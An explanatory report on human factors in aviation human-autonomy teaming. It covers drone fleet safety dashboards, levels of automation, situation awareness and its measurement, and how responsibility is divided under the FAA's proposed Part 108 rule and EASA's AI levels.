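# Human factors in human-autonomy teaming in aviation: roles, situation awareness, alerts and safety dashboards

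## What is human-autonomy teaming in aviation?

In human-autonomy teaming, people and autonomous machines work toward shared goals, and each takes account of what the other is doing. In aviation, the term covers airline cockpits, air traffic control, drone fleets and software that searches flight data for signs of danger. In all of these, machines are taking over tasks that people used to do by hand, and the people who remain responsible spend more of their time planning, monitoring and stepping in. Human factors specialists study how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment, and they try to find out what people need to do this new work well.

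In *Developing and testing two interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider (SDSP) tools*, Feldman, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe a scenario written for a study at NASA's Ames Research Center, in which a fleet manager has four delivery drones waiting for release. Two carry samples to and from particular buildings, a third delivers lunches and snacks, and the fourth picks up and drops off mail. None may fly above 122 metres (about 400 feet), and traffic is heavy enough that the two sample drones must follow a one-way system.

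*Development of a Safety Hazards Risk Assessment Tool for Uncrewed Aircraft System*, by Gujral, Lee and colleagues, describes the 2024 version of a NASA prototype that the fleet manager could use. The screen has one row for each drone and one column for each of six hazard services, which are programs that each predict one kind of hazard. Five cover hazards along the planned route: weak satellite navigation, radio interference, a battery running low, buildings and trees too close to the path, and harm to people below if the drone came down. The sixth predicts delays at the vertiport, the site where the drone lands. A green cell means the flight stays within its safety threshold, yellow means it comes near the threshold, and red means it crosses the threshold.

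Suppose the battery cell for the lunch drone is yellow. The fleet manager clicks on it, and a map shows where along the route the battery will reach its reserve limit. The fleet manager can redraw the route, change the departure time, pick another vertiport, ground the drone, or leave the plan alone and warn the remote pilot. The fleet manager has time to think because the drone hasn't taken off. But the wind and the actual flight path are still uncertain, so there is a real chance that the hazard never appears, and every precaution has a downside.

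### The people who decide

Gujral and colleagues compare the fleet manager to an airline dispatcher, who plans flights from the ground and releases them. Once the drones are in the air, a supervisor takes over. The supervisor, whom Gujral and colleagues call the pilot, monitors one or more automated aircraft and can intervene, but does not fly them by hand. The supervisor has less time and fewer choices than the fleet manager, mostly turning, changing height or landing early, and so probably needs a narrower range of information. An air traffic controller would direct these flights if they entered controlled airspace. The NASA prototype is for low, uncontrolled airspace, where drone operators are meant to rely on a separate traffic management system that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and industry are developing.

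Other people may affect the safety of these four flights without ever looking at them. A safety analyst searches the records of many flights for patterns that nobody could see in one. An executive decides what the organisation will change or pay for, and answers for the result. All of these people are decision makers, meaning they have authority to act on safety information, but the supervisor may have seconds to decide and the executive three months.

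### Automation, autonomy and teams

Automation carries out set tasks. The battery service is a plain case: it takes a flight plan, calculates when the charge will reach the reserve limit, and reports the answer. Autonomy also chooses among actions, within limits that people have set. The congestion service sits close to the boundary. Its developers first built it for use in flight, by a remote pilot or an automated one, to help decide whether to spend energy on arriving sooner, save energy and arrive later, or divert to another vertiport. An automated pilot that made this choice by itself would be exercising autonomy. In the planning version the choice stays with the fleet manager, who sees a ranked list of ways to clear the congestion. (The researchers wrote the options in the 2024 prototype by hand, to try out the idea.)

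Sources differ on where automation ends and autonomy begins, and some do not distinguish them. Prinzel, Krois and colleagues, in *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, place the two on a continuum and discuss them together because most of the human factors problems are common to both. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, use the words interchangeably. The National Academies' *In-Time Aviation Safety Management* (2018) uses "increasingly autonomous" for systems ranging from today's autopilots to drones that deal with controllers as if a pilot were on board. The distinction is still worth keeping because it affects what a supervisor should watch for. The main worry with automation is whether the machine did its task correctly, but the supervisor of an autonomous system must also ask whether it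 picked the right thing to do.

Putting a person next to an autonomous machine does not make a team. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Teaming*, make this point and ask for some cooperation and coordination in reaching goals. They had been designing ground stations to support airliners with one pilot in place of two, and they took their model of teamwork from crew resource management, the body of practice that teaches airline crews to share information and divide work. It has three elements:

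- **Transparency:** the person can see what the machine is doing and why.
- **Two-way communication:** person and machine can exchange goals, reasons and degrees of confidence, and either may hold information that the other lacks.
- **Operator-directed execution:** the person can delegate tasks, but keeps responsibility for the final decision.

One of their tools recommends airports for a flight that has to divert, but it has no effect on the aircraft until the dispatcher acts. The dispatcher sees how much weight the tool gives to factors such as arrival time and the services at the airport, and can move a slider to change the weights and get new recommendations.

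Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, set a stricter standard. They say the members of a human–machine team must be interdependent, meaning that the work goes better with the other member or cannot be done without it. The machine must also have enough freedom to perceive its surroundings, make decisions and learn from the results, and they think current systems have too little. The diversion tool probably would not meet this standard, because Battiste and colleagues say that programmers supplied all its knowledge. The fleet manager's dashboard meets neither standard. It is a tool, because it accepts settings and thresholds but cannot discuss a goal, and it does none of the work beyond prediction.

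That may be adequate. *Human-AI Teaming*, a paper on the EU-funded project JARVIS, lists questions from a workshop of digital-assistant designers, including whether a given job needs a teammate or only a tool. For much of the equipment now in use or on trial, "teaming" describes the designers' goal more than what they have built.

### Which part of the work does the machine do?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, considered which functions to automate and how far. They separated four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set the level of automation separately at each stage, so a single overall level is a poor description of a system that does all the calculation but makes none of the decisions. They argued that these choices need care because automation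 "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A machine that takes over one task usually changes the person's job rather than just making it smaller.

Mosier and colleagues give a lower and a higher level for every stage, drawn from the cockpit:

| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | An alarm tells the pilot that something needs attention | An alert names the system concerned |
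| Analysing it | One display brings the relevant readings together | The software suggests a diagnosis |
| Deciding | The software offers a choice of actions | The software commands one action, such as "climb, climb" |
| Acting | The machine acts after the person consents | The machine acts on its own |

The fleet manager's dashboard has a fairly high level of automation in the first two rows, because it gathers the data and predicts where on the route the hazards are. It has no function in the fourth row, and for most hazards it has none in the third.

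Older scales arrange the levels in a single sequence. The best known, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, has ten steps. At the bottom, the person makes every decision. Further up, the computer offers all the alternatives, then some, then one. At the fifth step, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. If the person is busy or has not noticed the suggestion, nothing happens at the fifth step, but the computer carries out its choice at the sixth. At the top, the computer decides and acts without the person.

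Mica Endsley and David Kaber published another ten-step scale in 1999. Mosier and colleagues point out that its seventh step resembles Sheridan's third, so describing a system as "level 7 automation" without naming the scale tells the reader very little. Christopher Wickens and co-workers later combined stage and level into the degree of automation, which rises as the machine does more within a stage and as it moves into the later stages. Mosier and colleagues trace a more basic criticism to the US Defense Science Board, that all such schemes divide tasks between person and machine and leave little room for the ways in which the two might do one task together. This criticism is partly valid for human-autonomy teaming, but the four stages are still a good way to describe what a particular product does.

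### Awareness, workload and the loop

A person who has to step in must know what is going on. This knowledge is called situation awareness, and the usual account of it comes from Endsley (1995), *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. Its three levels, from lowest to highest, are perceiving what matters in the situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen soon. They are unrelated to levels of automation. For example, a supervisor might see that the lunch drone's battery is at 45 per cent, understand that this is low for the halfway point because of a headwind, and project that a four-minute wait at the vertiport would take the battery below its reserve. A display can support perception well but leave understanding and projection entirely to the person, which is one reason researchers try to measure the levels separately.

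Endsley names attention and working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind at once, as critical limits on situation awareness. These limits connect situation awareness to workload, the demand of a task relative to a person's capacity. The same four drones can be a light load for a rested supervisor on a calm morning and too much for a tired one when two alerts arrive together. Designers often add automation to reduce workload. According to Mosier and colleagues, every degree of automation trades workload against speed of response and situation awareness, so a designer who looks only at workload may overlook a drop in situation awareness.

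People in the field describe the person's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that keeps a flight on course.

- **In the loop:** the person does part of the cycle, and the action waits for them. The fleet manager who must approve each release is in the loop.
- **On the loop:** the machine runs the cycle while the person watches and can intervene, as a supervisor does with drones in flight.
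- **Over the loop:** the person does not watch continuously. They set goals and limits beforehand, and the machine calls on them when it meets something that it cannot resolve.

The last term is used more loosely than the other two, and one person can hold different positions toward different aircraft at the same time. Mosier and colleagues explain that lower levels of automation keep a person in the loop by requiring them to pay attention, analyse, choose or give consent. Without those demands, the person may lose both awareness and readiness to act, which is the out-of-the-loop problem.

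### Safety management, and doing it in time

Beyond decisions on single flights, airlines manage safety as organisations through a safety management system (SMS). The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, defines an SMS as a systematic approach to managing safety that includes the necessary structures, accountability, responsibilities, policies and procedures. Prinzel and colleagues list four components. Safety policy sets objectives and assigns accountability for them. Risk management identifies hazards and designs controls for them. Safety assurance checks in daily operation that the controls work, and safety promotion includes training and communication. If flight data or crew reports gathered for safety assurance show that a control is failing or that a new hazard has appeared, the matter goes back to risk management.

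The National Academies observed that programmes which pool flight data and safety reports typically need months to collect and distribute the material, and then more months or years to find a problem and work out a solution. That is fast enough to correct a flaw in a training course, but too slow to deal with a battery that will run low the same afternoon.

In-time safety management is meant to monitor, assess and mitigate risk soon enough to change the outcome, either in flight or beforehand, for instance by postponing a departure. NASA calls its concept the In-Time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS). NASA had earlier used the term "real-time", but the National Academies' committee preferred "in-time" because some risks show up within seconds and others only as a trend over hours or days. The committee left out changes that take weeks or longer, such as revised pilot training, and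 sudden catastrophic failures, such as an engine bursting, which no such system could be expected to predict.

Prinzel and colleagues describe the work as a cycle of four functions, and stress that it extends an SMS rather than replacing it. For the lunch drone, monitoring means collecting data on the battery's condition, the wind and the state of the vertiport. Assessing means working out from these data that the drone would land below its battery reserve. Mitigating means shortening the route or delaying the departure. Assuring means checking that the change reduced the risk and that controls of this kind keep working from flight to flight. Software can do much of the monitoring and assessing. The human role is least settled in mitigation. The National Academies expected the system mostly to recommend actions to people, but allowed that it might start an urgent one by itself. NASA has been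 testing how the parts work together in simulations and drone flights.

The two timescales need different kinds of safety dashboard. One kind, like the fleet manager's, covers particular flights. Each row is an aircraft, the colours show predictions, and the user can respond by changing a route within minutes. A red cell means that a certain drone should probably not leave as planned. The other kind covers a whole operation. It shows safety performance indicators, which are the rates and counts that an organisation tracks to judge its safety. Its users are analysts and executives, who can change a procedure, a maintenance schedule or a budget. Red on this dashboard may mean that low-battery landings have risen above the company's limit this quarter, even though every drone now in the air is fine.

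## Who is responsible for what when machines take over flight tasks?

Suppose the fleet manager released the lunch drone despite its yellow battery cell, and the headwind is stronger than forecast. The drone is six minutes from its destination, its battery is draining too fast, and another vertiport is closer. Someone or something has to notice the problem, decide whether to divert, turn the drone, and answer for the result if the choice was wrong. A pilot who flies by hand does all four. Automation can take over any combination of the first three, but it can't answer for the result, because nobody can fine a program or question it at an inquiry.

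### One diversion under four arrangements

Under manual control, the remote pilot reads the battery gauge, compares the charge with the distance left, and steers to the nearer vertiport. The FAA's current rules for small drones suit this arrangement because they tie responsibility for the flight to the ability to control it. *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), makes this pilot "directly responsible" for the operation and gives them final authority over it. A later paragraph, in CustomsMobile's copy of the same section, requires the pilot to have the ability to direct the aircraft.

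Under management by consent, the fifth step of Sheridan's scale, the machine waits for approval before acting. The software detects the shortfall, calculates that the second vertiport is within reach, and shows the supervisor a request to divert. If the supervisor approves, the drone diverts automatically. If the supervisor is too busy to answer, the drone continues toward a destination it may not reach with its reserve intact.

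At the sixth step, management by exception, the machine acts unless a person vetoes it. The same software now displays a notice that the drone will divert in twenty seconds, and the drone turns unless the supervisor cancels. The supervisor still decides whether to interfere, but nothing else, and the machine sets the deadline.

Under full delegation, the drone diverts by itself, and the supervisor may learn of it from a changed line on the map. People still shaped this decision earlier, when they chose the battery reserve, the list of acceptable vertiports and the aircraft.

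| Arrangement | Who notices | Who decides | Who acts | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Remote pilot | Remote pilot | Remote pilot | Remote pilot |
| Consent | Software, perhaps also the supervisor | Supervisor | Drone, after approval | Supervisor, for approving or for not replying |
| Exception | Software, perhaps also the supervisor | Software, unless the supervisor vetoes | Drone, after the deadline | Supervisor, for not stopping it |
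| Full delegation | Software | Software, within limits people set earlier | Drone | Disputed: supervisor, operating company or manufacturer |

Consent and exception work much the same while the supervisor is paying attention, but they differ when prompts are missed. Suppose a supervisor receives 100 prompts to divert, 80 for real battery shortfalls and 20 for drones that would have landed safely anyway, and misses one in twenty. About four of the five missed prompts will be for real shortfalls. Under consent, those four drones fly on with failing batteries because nobody approved the diversion. Under exception, all five divert, and only one of the stops is unnecessary. A late lunch delivery does little harm, so exception looks better here. It would look worse if the automatic action were itself dangerous, such as cutting the motors and opening a parachute above a road.

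If the radio link fails, nobody can approve or veto a drone's actions, so every remotely supervised drone must be able to make some decisions itself. Prinzel, Ellis and colleagues, in *Examining the Changing Roles and Responsibilities of Humans*, give a lost link as an example of a safety decision that the vehicle would make locally. In their scheme for early air taxi and drone services, the vehicle also executes the flight plan, checks its own health and corrects deviations from its path. The person validates the plan before departure, responds to alerts, diagnoses anomalies, and reroutes the flight when airspace closes. Either the vehicle or the person could be responsible for responding to a weakening battery, depending on how many minutes of power are left.

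They also outline four levels of maturity and score how much the machine does at each. With a person on the loop, the machine scores 2 for monitoring, 2 for assessing and 1 for mitigating. With a person over the loop, the scores are 3, 3 and 2, and the mitigation score matches the other two only at full autonomy. The scores are notional, but they reflect a reasonable expectation that machines will take over monitoring and assessing before people trust them to act.

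### Responsibility without the means to use it

Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said in a 2026 conference talk that a person can delegate authority to a machine and later revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (Aerospace America, 2026). Under FAA rules, the pilot in command, remote or on board, is legally responsible however much automation is running. By that standard, the last column above should list the remote pilot in every row.

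This is fair as long as the person can act on the responsibility. The lunch drone's supervisor might see a request to divert with no reason attached, and so have no grounds for refusing it. The twenty-second notice might appear while another drone needs attention. Or the supervisor might know that the second vertiport has just closed for a medical helicopter, but have no command to send the drone elsewhere. The supervisor lacks information in the first case, time in the second and authority in the third, but the log will look much the same in each, showing that a person was on duty and the drone went to the wrong place. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

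More time doesn't fully make up for missing knowledge. Prinzel and colleagues point out that people need both enough time and a deep understanding of the system to handle an exception, and that without them they may fail to act or make things worse. Training can supply the understanding, but skills fade when people seldom use them.

Designers often automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge criticised this practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), observing that designers who regard the operator as unreliable still rely on that operator for the tasks they don't know how to automate. The remaining work tends to consist of long stretches of monitoring and an occasional emergency. Pritchett, citing a 1951 National Research Council report, noted that people are poor monitors. She added that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their own limits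 and call for help, so the human supervisor must watch for trouble and catch it in time.

She would instead let machines take the dull tasks, such as routine radio calls and broad system checks, while pilots keep flying enough to stay skilled and engaged. That seems sensible for an airliner, but it is less useful for the supervisor of a delivery drone, who does no hand-flying.

The manufacturer's role makes responsibility even harder to assign. According to ASTM, a standards organisation, the people who made operational decisions, such as pilots and dispatchers, used to belong to the company operating the flight, but the manufacturer's automation will now in effect make some of those decisions. An engineer who set the lunch drone's diversion rule two years ago had more influence over today's landing than the supervisor did, and works for a different company.

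Aviation has a precedent for sharing responsibility. On scheduled US airline flights, the dispatcher and the pilot in command are jointly responsible, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Both are trained people who must agree that the flight can go safely, and either can refuse. A supervisor and a diversion program don't share responsibility in that sense, because only the supervisor can hold it.

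### The FAA's answer for drones

The FAA has proposed to move much of the responsibility from the individual to the company. Its draft rule, Part 108, covers flights beyond visual line of sight, meaning that nobody on the ground keeps the drone in view. Operators now need special permission for most such flights. In the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency describes two positions, neither of which would require a pilot certificate:

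- **Operations supervisor:** responsible for overall safety and security, including compliance with the rules and staff training.
- **Flight coordinator:** directly oversees the aircraft and intervenes if necessary to keep conditions safe.

The titles are confusing, because the operations supervisor is a manager. It is the flight coordinator who would watch the lunch drone.

The FAA expects systems rather than people to control these drones, so it wants to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", according to the draft rule's preamble, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025). The agency would make the operations supervisor "directly responsible" for the safety and security of every drone the company flies, with final authority over how they operate. The current rule describes a remote pilot in almost the same terms, but the supervisor might oversee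 a whole fleet and never touch the controls. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) locates the supervisor's duties in section 108.305 of the draft and the rule on who may direct flights in section 108.310. Another section would limit how many aircraft a coordinator may handle.

The coordinator would be able to intervene only in limited ways. The FAA would not allow designs that rely on a stick, throttle, pedals or a hand controller with joysticks. It would accept buttons, knobs and touchscreens for simple commands, such as changing speed, altitude or heading. That is probably enough for the lunch drone, because a coordinator who spots the shortfall can at least turn it toward the nearer vertiport. The coordinator would need five hours' experience operating that make and model within the past year, but no medical certificate.

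There might also be no coordinator at all, because by DroneXL's reading, the draft requires one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. The fact sheet lists both positions as required for certified operators, the class with larger or riskier operations, and mentions no such exception, but it is a short summary and may have left the exception out. If DroneXL is right, the draft permits full delegation, and the manufacturer decides, with the FAA's acceptance, whether a person has to monitor the flights.

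This rule should narrow the gap between responsibility and authority, but may not close it. The company chooses the aircraft, trains the staff and sets their workload, so it controls more of what leads to a bad diversion than a coordinator with a touchscreen does. But it can answer properly for the software only if it can find out why the software did what it did. It could also still blame the coordinator internally, regardless of the rule.

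By October 2025, the FAA had received more than 3,000 comments on the draft, many of them critical. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that industry groups and operators warned that the limits on manual control would remove human intervention as a safeguard and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. Pilot Institute, a training company, objected that the interface rule would prevent manual control when satellite navigation fails (DroneXL, 2025). TTD, a federation of transport unions, objected that commercial operators would face reduced requirements for entering the airspace.

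Several of these critics earn their living from trained pilots or represent them. The satellite navigation objection still seems strong, because the automation may depend on the lost signal, and a heading button won't necessarily land the drone safely. A pilot with a control stick might land it, but only with a good video link and recent practice. If the FAA keeps the restriction, the manufacturer will have to show that the drone can land safely by itself without the signal.

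None of this is law yet. The final text went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, and a day later *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had missed it and the review was continuing. When the FAA reopened comments in January 2026, it asked about right of way and how aircraft make their positions known electronically. It did not ask about roles, but the final rule could still change them. Either way, the remote pilot in command will remain, since, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, Part 108 is a separate route alongside the existing rules for small drones.

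### Europe's levels, and the question of one pilot

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into three levels, each with two parts, by how much authority the person keeps. At level 1 the machine assists, either by helping to gather and analyse information (1A) or by supporting a decision (1B). Level 2 is human-AI teaming. At 2A the machine cooperates, carrying out decisions and actions under the person's direction, and at 2B it collaborates, working with the person on a shared goal, and the two can redistribute tasks as they go. Level 3 is advanced automation. At 3A the person steps in mainly when the machine raises an alert, and at 3B nobody supervises it.

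In EASA's scheme, the person keeps full authority up to level 2A, has only partial authority at 2B, and has little or none at level 3. A tool that only recommends a diversion would be at 1B. Management by consent corresponds roughly to 2A, management by exception to 2B, and full delegation to level 3. The levels don't match exactly because EASA also considers how the person and machine communicate. EASA uses "teaming" for a stage between assistance and autonomy, while Pritchett uses it for a way of designing systems at any stage. This is one reason people who argue about teaming often misunderstand each other.

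EASA also commissioned a study of two ways to fly airliners with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one flies alone during cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot does the whole flight. The researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, concluded in 2025 that with present cockpit designs it is not possible to show convincingly that extended minimum-crew operations are as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot may fall ill or doze off with nobody to notice, and even toilet breaks are a problem. A colleague who has just woken up needs time before they can think clearly, and meanwhile nobody cross-checks the first pilot's work.

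This finding concerns a lack of proof for one generation of cockpits, and it gives no estimate of how many extra accidents there would be. But it exposes a weakness in the two middle arrangements. If the only pilot is unconscious, automation that needs consent will wait indefinitely, and automation that acts by exception will proceed with nobody able to veto a mistake. A cockpit with one pilot therefore needs automation that can be left in charge, at least for a while, and full single-pilot operation needs it for the entire flight.

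People's World's *Airline pilots outraged over one-pilot proposal* quotes the Air Line Pilots Association's leader, Ambrosi, who fears that foreign regulators will persuade the International Civil Aviation Organization to set global standards for single-pilot flights, and that market pressure would then push US airlines to follow. A group of US senators has also written in opposition. The union has jobs to protect, but EASA, which does not, published a study that supports the union's position for the cockpits flying today.

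### Are people the weak point?

The argument for taking people out of routine control often starts with how many accidents involve human error. In a 2000 report for the FAA, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann wrote that human error had been implicated in 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents. If people contribute to most accidents, the reasoning goes, giving them less to do should prevent some.

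This view has other support besides the statistic. Software doesn't get tired, and it can react within a fraction of a second. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness and could not have approved the maneuver. Delivery companies also have an economic reason, since they can't afford a pilot for each delivery. In its preamble to Part 108, the FAA bases its argument less on human error than on the industry's growing reliance on technology rather than human intervention.

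Pritchett responded to the statistic by saying that pilots are involved in 100 per cent of accidents, because they are on the aircraft trying to fix the problem. She said that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights, where pilots usually deal with them as routine work. In just over half of accidents, something technical fails and the pilots cannot resolve it.

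Her figure and the 70 to 80 per cent can both be correct, because the same accident can count towards both. If they applied to the same set of accidents, at least a fifth of those accidents would have to be in both groups. For example, if a pump fails and the crew chooses the wrong checklist, the accident counts as human error even though a machine started it. People who quote the number tend to forget that "implicated" is a much weaker claim than "caused".

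The larger fault of a statistic drawn only from accidents is that it leaves out flights that had a malfunction but no accident. Airlines have roughly one or two accidents per million flights. By Pritchett's figure, about 200,000 flights in every million have a malfunction, and nearly all of them end normally.

Pilots presumably prevent fewer than 200,000 accidents per million flights, since many of the malfunctions must be trivial and a backup system would have dealt with some of the others. Pritchett's 20 per cent figure also leaves out the occasions when pilots corrected their own mistakes, which shouldn't count as rescues. A fair comparison would need the accident rate for the same flights without people in control, and nobody has that for airliners. Neither the 70 to 80 per cent figure nor the 20 per cent figure can therefore show whether removing people makes flying safer or less safe.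 Pritchett's figure does show that pilots do a good deal of safety work that accident reports don't record, and anyone who wants to remove them has to say what will do that work instead.

Removing the pilot does not remove human error either. If the lunch drone comes down in a car park because an engineer set the reserve too low, a person still made the mistake, and every drone of that type now has the same error.

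### Teammate or tool?

Pritchett wants humans and machines to have interdependent roles, with their tasks coordinated rather than simply divided. She would judge an autonomous system partly by how well it works as a teammate. It should announce what it is doing and why, ask for help when it nears its limits, adapt when goals change, and explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp. Her model is the pilot who tells a colleague in advance that she will slow down if they hit turbulence. She concedes that such systems are harder to design than independent ones.

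The University of Notre Dame's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky* gives the example of a drone at a wildfire that flies a preset grid by itself while a human operator makes adjustments on instructions from the ground crew. It argues that the draft Part 108 rule, with its supervisory roles and assumption of near-total autonomy, does not describe that operator's job well.

Others think the word "teammate" does harm. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it leads designers to imitate people when they should be building powerful tools that people control and answer for. The diversion program cannot refuse an order, lose a licence or feel ashamed, as a human colleague can. A supervisor who thinks of the program as a colleague may also assume that it will notice things nobody programmed it to detect, such as the medical helicopter.

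The two sides disagree less about responsibility than it seems, since Pritchett also holds that it stays with a person. Most of her list could serve as a specification for a good tool. For example, designers don't need a theory of teamwork to build a battery display that gives its reasons and shows how uncertain it is. The two sides disagree about initiative, that is, whether the machine should start exchanges with the person, ask for information and propose a different division of the work, or should behave predictably and wait for commands.

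How to divide responsibility between a person and a machine probably depends on what the person knows that the machine doesn't. At a wildfire, the operator hears the ground crew, so a drone that could ask where the crew had moved would be more useful than one that only followed its grid. On a routine delivery, the supervisor may know nothing about the drone's battery that isn't already in the software, and answering the drone's questions takes attention away from other drones. In that case, it seems better to use the drone as a simple tool or delegate the flight to it entirely, until something comes up that only the supervisor has heard about, such as a closed vertiport.

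## What does a supervisor need to know, and how is situation awareness measured?

A drone collects far more data than its supervisor can use, but still misses some of the information the supervisor needs. To work out which information matters, human factors specialists often use goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced operators, writes down their goals, and lists the decisions each goal requires. For each decision, the analyst asks what the operator must perceive, understand and project. The analyst tries to ignore existing equipment at this stage, because otherwise the list will only describe current displays.

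### From a goal to a list of facts

Here is a short version for one goal: land this aircraft safely with the battery it has.

| Decision | Perceive | Understand | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it reach the planned vertiport? | Charge, rate of drain, distance left, wind | Whether the charge is low for this point in the flight, and why | Charge on landing, including any wait |
| Where else could it land? | Nearby vertiports, and which are open | Which ones are in reach and can take this drone | Charge on landing at each, and whether a pad will be free |
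| How long can the decision wait? | Position, speed, delay on the radio link | Which option will disappear first | The time when the nearer vertiport goes out of reach |
| What will the drone do by itself? | Its current mode, any countdown | Which rule it is following | Its next action, including what it does if the link fails |

Suppose the lunch drone has 30 per cent of its charge left, uses 3 per cent a minute, and should land with a reserve of at least 15 per cent. Its destination is six minutes away, so it would arrive with only 12 per cent. It could reach the other vertiport in three minutes with 21 per cent, and wait two minutes for a free pad before its charge fell to the reserve. A supervisor who sees only "30 per cent" has perceived the charge correctly, but has to do this arithmetic before deciding what to do, perhaps while watching three other drones.

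The table also includes facts that a battery gauge can't supply. The second vertiport's operators know whether it is open, and their system has to pass that on. The last row is included because the drone may divert on its own, so the supervisor has to predict the software's behavior as well as the battery's.

Other decision makers need different facts for the same goal. The fleet manager, for example, asks the first two questions before departure, using forecasts instead of measurements.

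Goal-directed task analysis is less exact than the table suggests. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, describes the method's instructions as largely conceptual, with ambiguities that analysts must settle by judgement. Two competent analysts could therefore produce different tables for the same goal.

### What a remote supervisor loses

A pilot on board has much the same questions but can answer some of them without looking at a display. The pilot can hear a motor change pitch, feel a gust through the seat, or see through the windscreen that another aircraft is on the pad. A remote supervisor gets none of this unless a sensor detects it, the radio link carries it and a display presents it. Cameras restore part of the outside view, but it is usually narrower than the view from the cockpit.

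The link also adds delay. Suppose the video takes half a second to arrive, the supervisor takes two seconds to respond, and the command to turn takes another half second to reach the drone. At 15 metres per second, the drone flies 45 metres after the event before it starts to turn. This delay matters little for a battery problem with minutes to spare, but a great deal if another drone is closing in. Delay also makes steering by hand difficult, because the operator sees the effect of each correction late and tends to overcorrect.

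Remote supervisors also find it harder to interpret a lack of change. If the picture hasn't changed for five seconds, the drone may be hovering steadily or the link may have frozen. Supervisors therefore need information that pilots on board seldom have to think about, such as how old each reading is and whether the aircraft received the last command.

### What a list of 240 parameters settles

In 2021 the Flight Safety Foundation published a NASA-sponsored review of the data needed for humanitarian drone flights. It worked with drone operators and humanitarian groups to write three near-future scenarios: the aftermath of a hurricane, a wildfire in northern California, and the delivery of a defibrillator to a city park. Experts in workshops identified 14 risks common to all three, including loss of the navigation signal, failure of the command link, fast-changing weather and out-of-date terrain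 data. The Foundation then examined what information people and systems would exchange while planning and flying each mission, and compared the result with an earlier NASA catalogue. The expanded list had 240 data parameters, from remote identification codes to local weather around buildings. It also had a class for documents such as checklists and maintenance manuals.

A list like this helps engineers decide what data to collect and in what format. It doesn't specify who needs each item, when they need it or what should be displayed beside it. NASA's information classes have the same limitation, since *The Future of Safety Management* (Ellis, 2024) sorts them by who supplies the data, such as the air traffic service, the operator or the vehicle. Four drones with 240 values each would give a supervisor 960 numbers, and the most useful one, the predicted charge on landing, might still be missing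 because nobody had calculated it from the others.

The defibrillator scenario shows how a supervisor's needs can change within one flight. The drone loses its link to the ground station, continues under preset procedures, and receives changes to its route directly from the traffic management network. When the link comes back, the supervisor first needs to know what changed in the meantime. A designer working from a list of parameters would see that the new route should be displayed, but not that its difference from the old one should be highlighted.

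The psychologist Richard Pew distinguished three kinds of awareness, which helps to separate the two problems. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could have from the information available, and actual awareness is what a person has. Charles Billings, a veteran aviation safety researcher, explained the consequences in a commentary in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). If attainable awareness falls too far short of the ideal, the system usually isn't providing information that people need. If experts' actual awareness keeps falling short of what is attainable, the cause is how the system presents the information or how the experts were trained. The 240 parameters mostly concern the first gap. Display design concerns the second, and finding the size of that gap requires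 measuring what people know.

### Asking people what they know

One of the two main methods is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised. It has five steps:

1. The researchers turn the information requirements into questions with right answers, such as "Will the lunch drone land above its reserve?"
2. A participant does the job in a simulator.
3. At a moment the participant can't predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the screens.
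4. The participant answers a selection of questions covering perception, understanding and projection.
5. The simulation resumes, and the researchers mark the answers against what was true at the freeze.

The other method is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. The experimenter asks one question at a time, and the participant can put it off until they are ready. The experimenter records whether the answer was right and how long it took. A quick correct answer suggests that the participant either knew the fact or knew where to find it.

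This difference matters for supervisors because someone watching eight drones has no reason to memorise eight battery levels that are always on the screen. They would score poorly on SAGAT for not remembering the levels, but well on SPAM for finding them quickly. But SPAM has its own bias, because people may postpone the questions until they are less busy, when awareness is least likely to fail. Its scores also correlate with workload, so a slow answer may only mean that the person was busy.

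*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports Endsley's reviews, which compare how often each method detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected. SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64 per cent. Freezing the task, as SAGAT does, also seems to do less harm than one might expect. None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT hurt performance or raised workload, but 6 of 15 found such an effect for SPAM.

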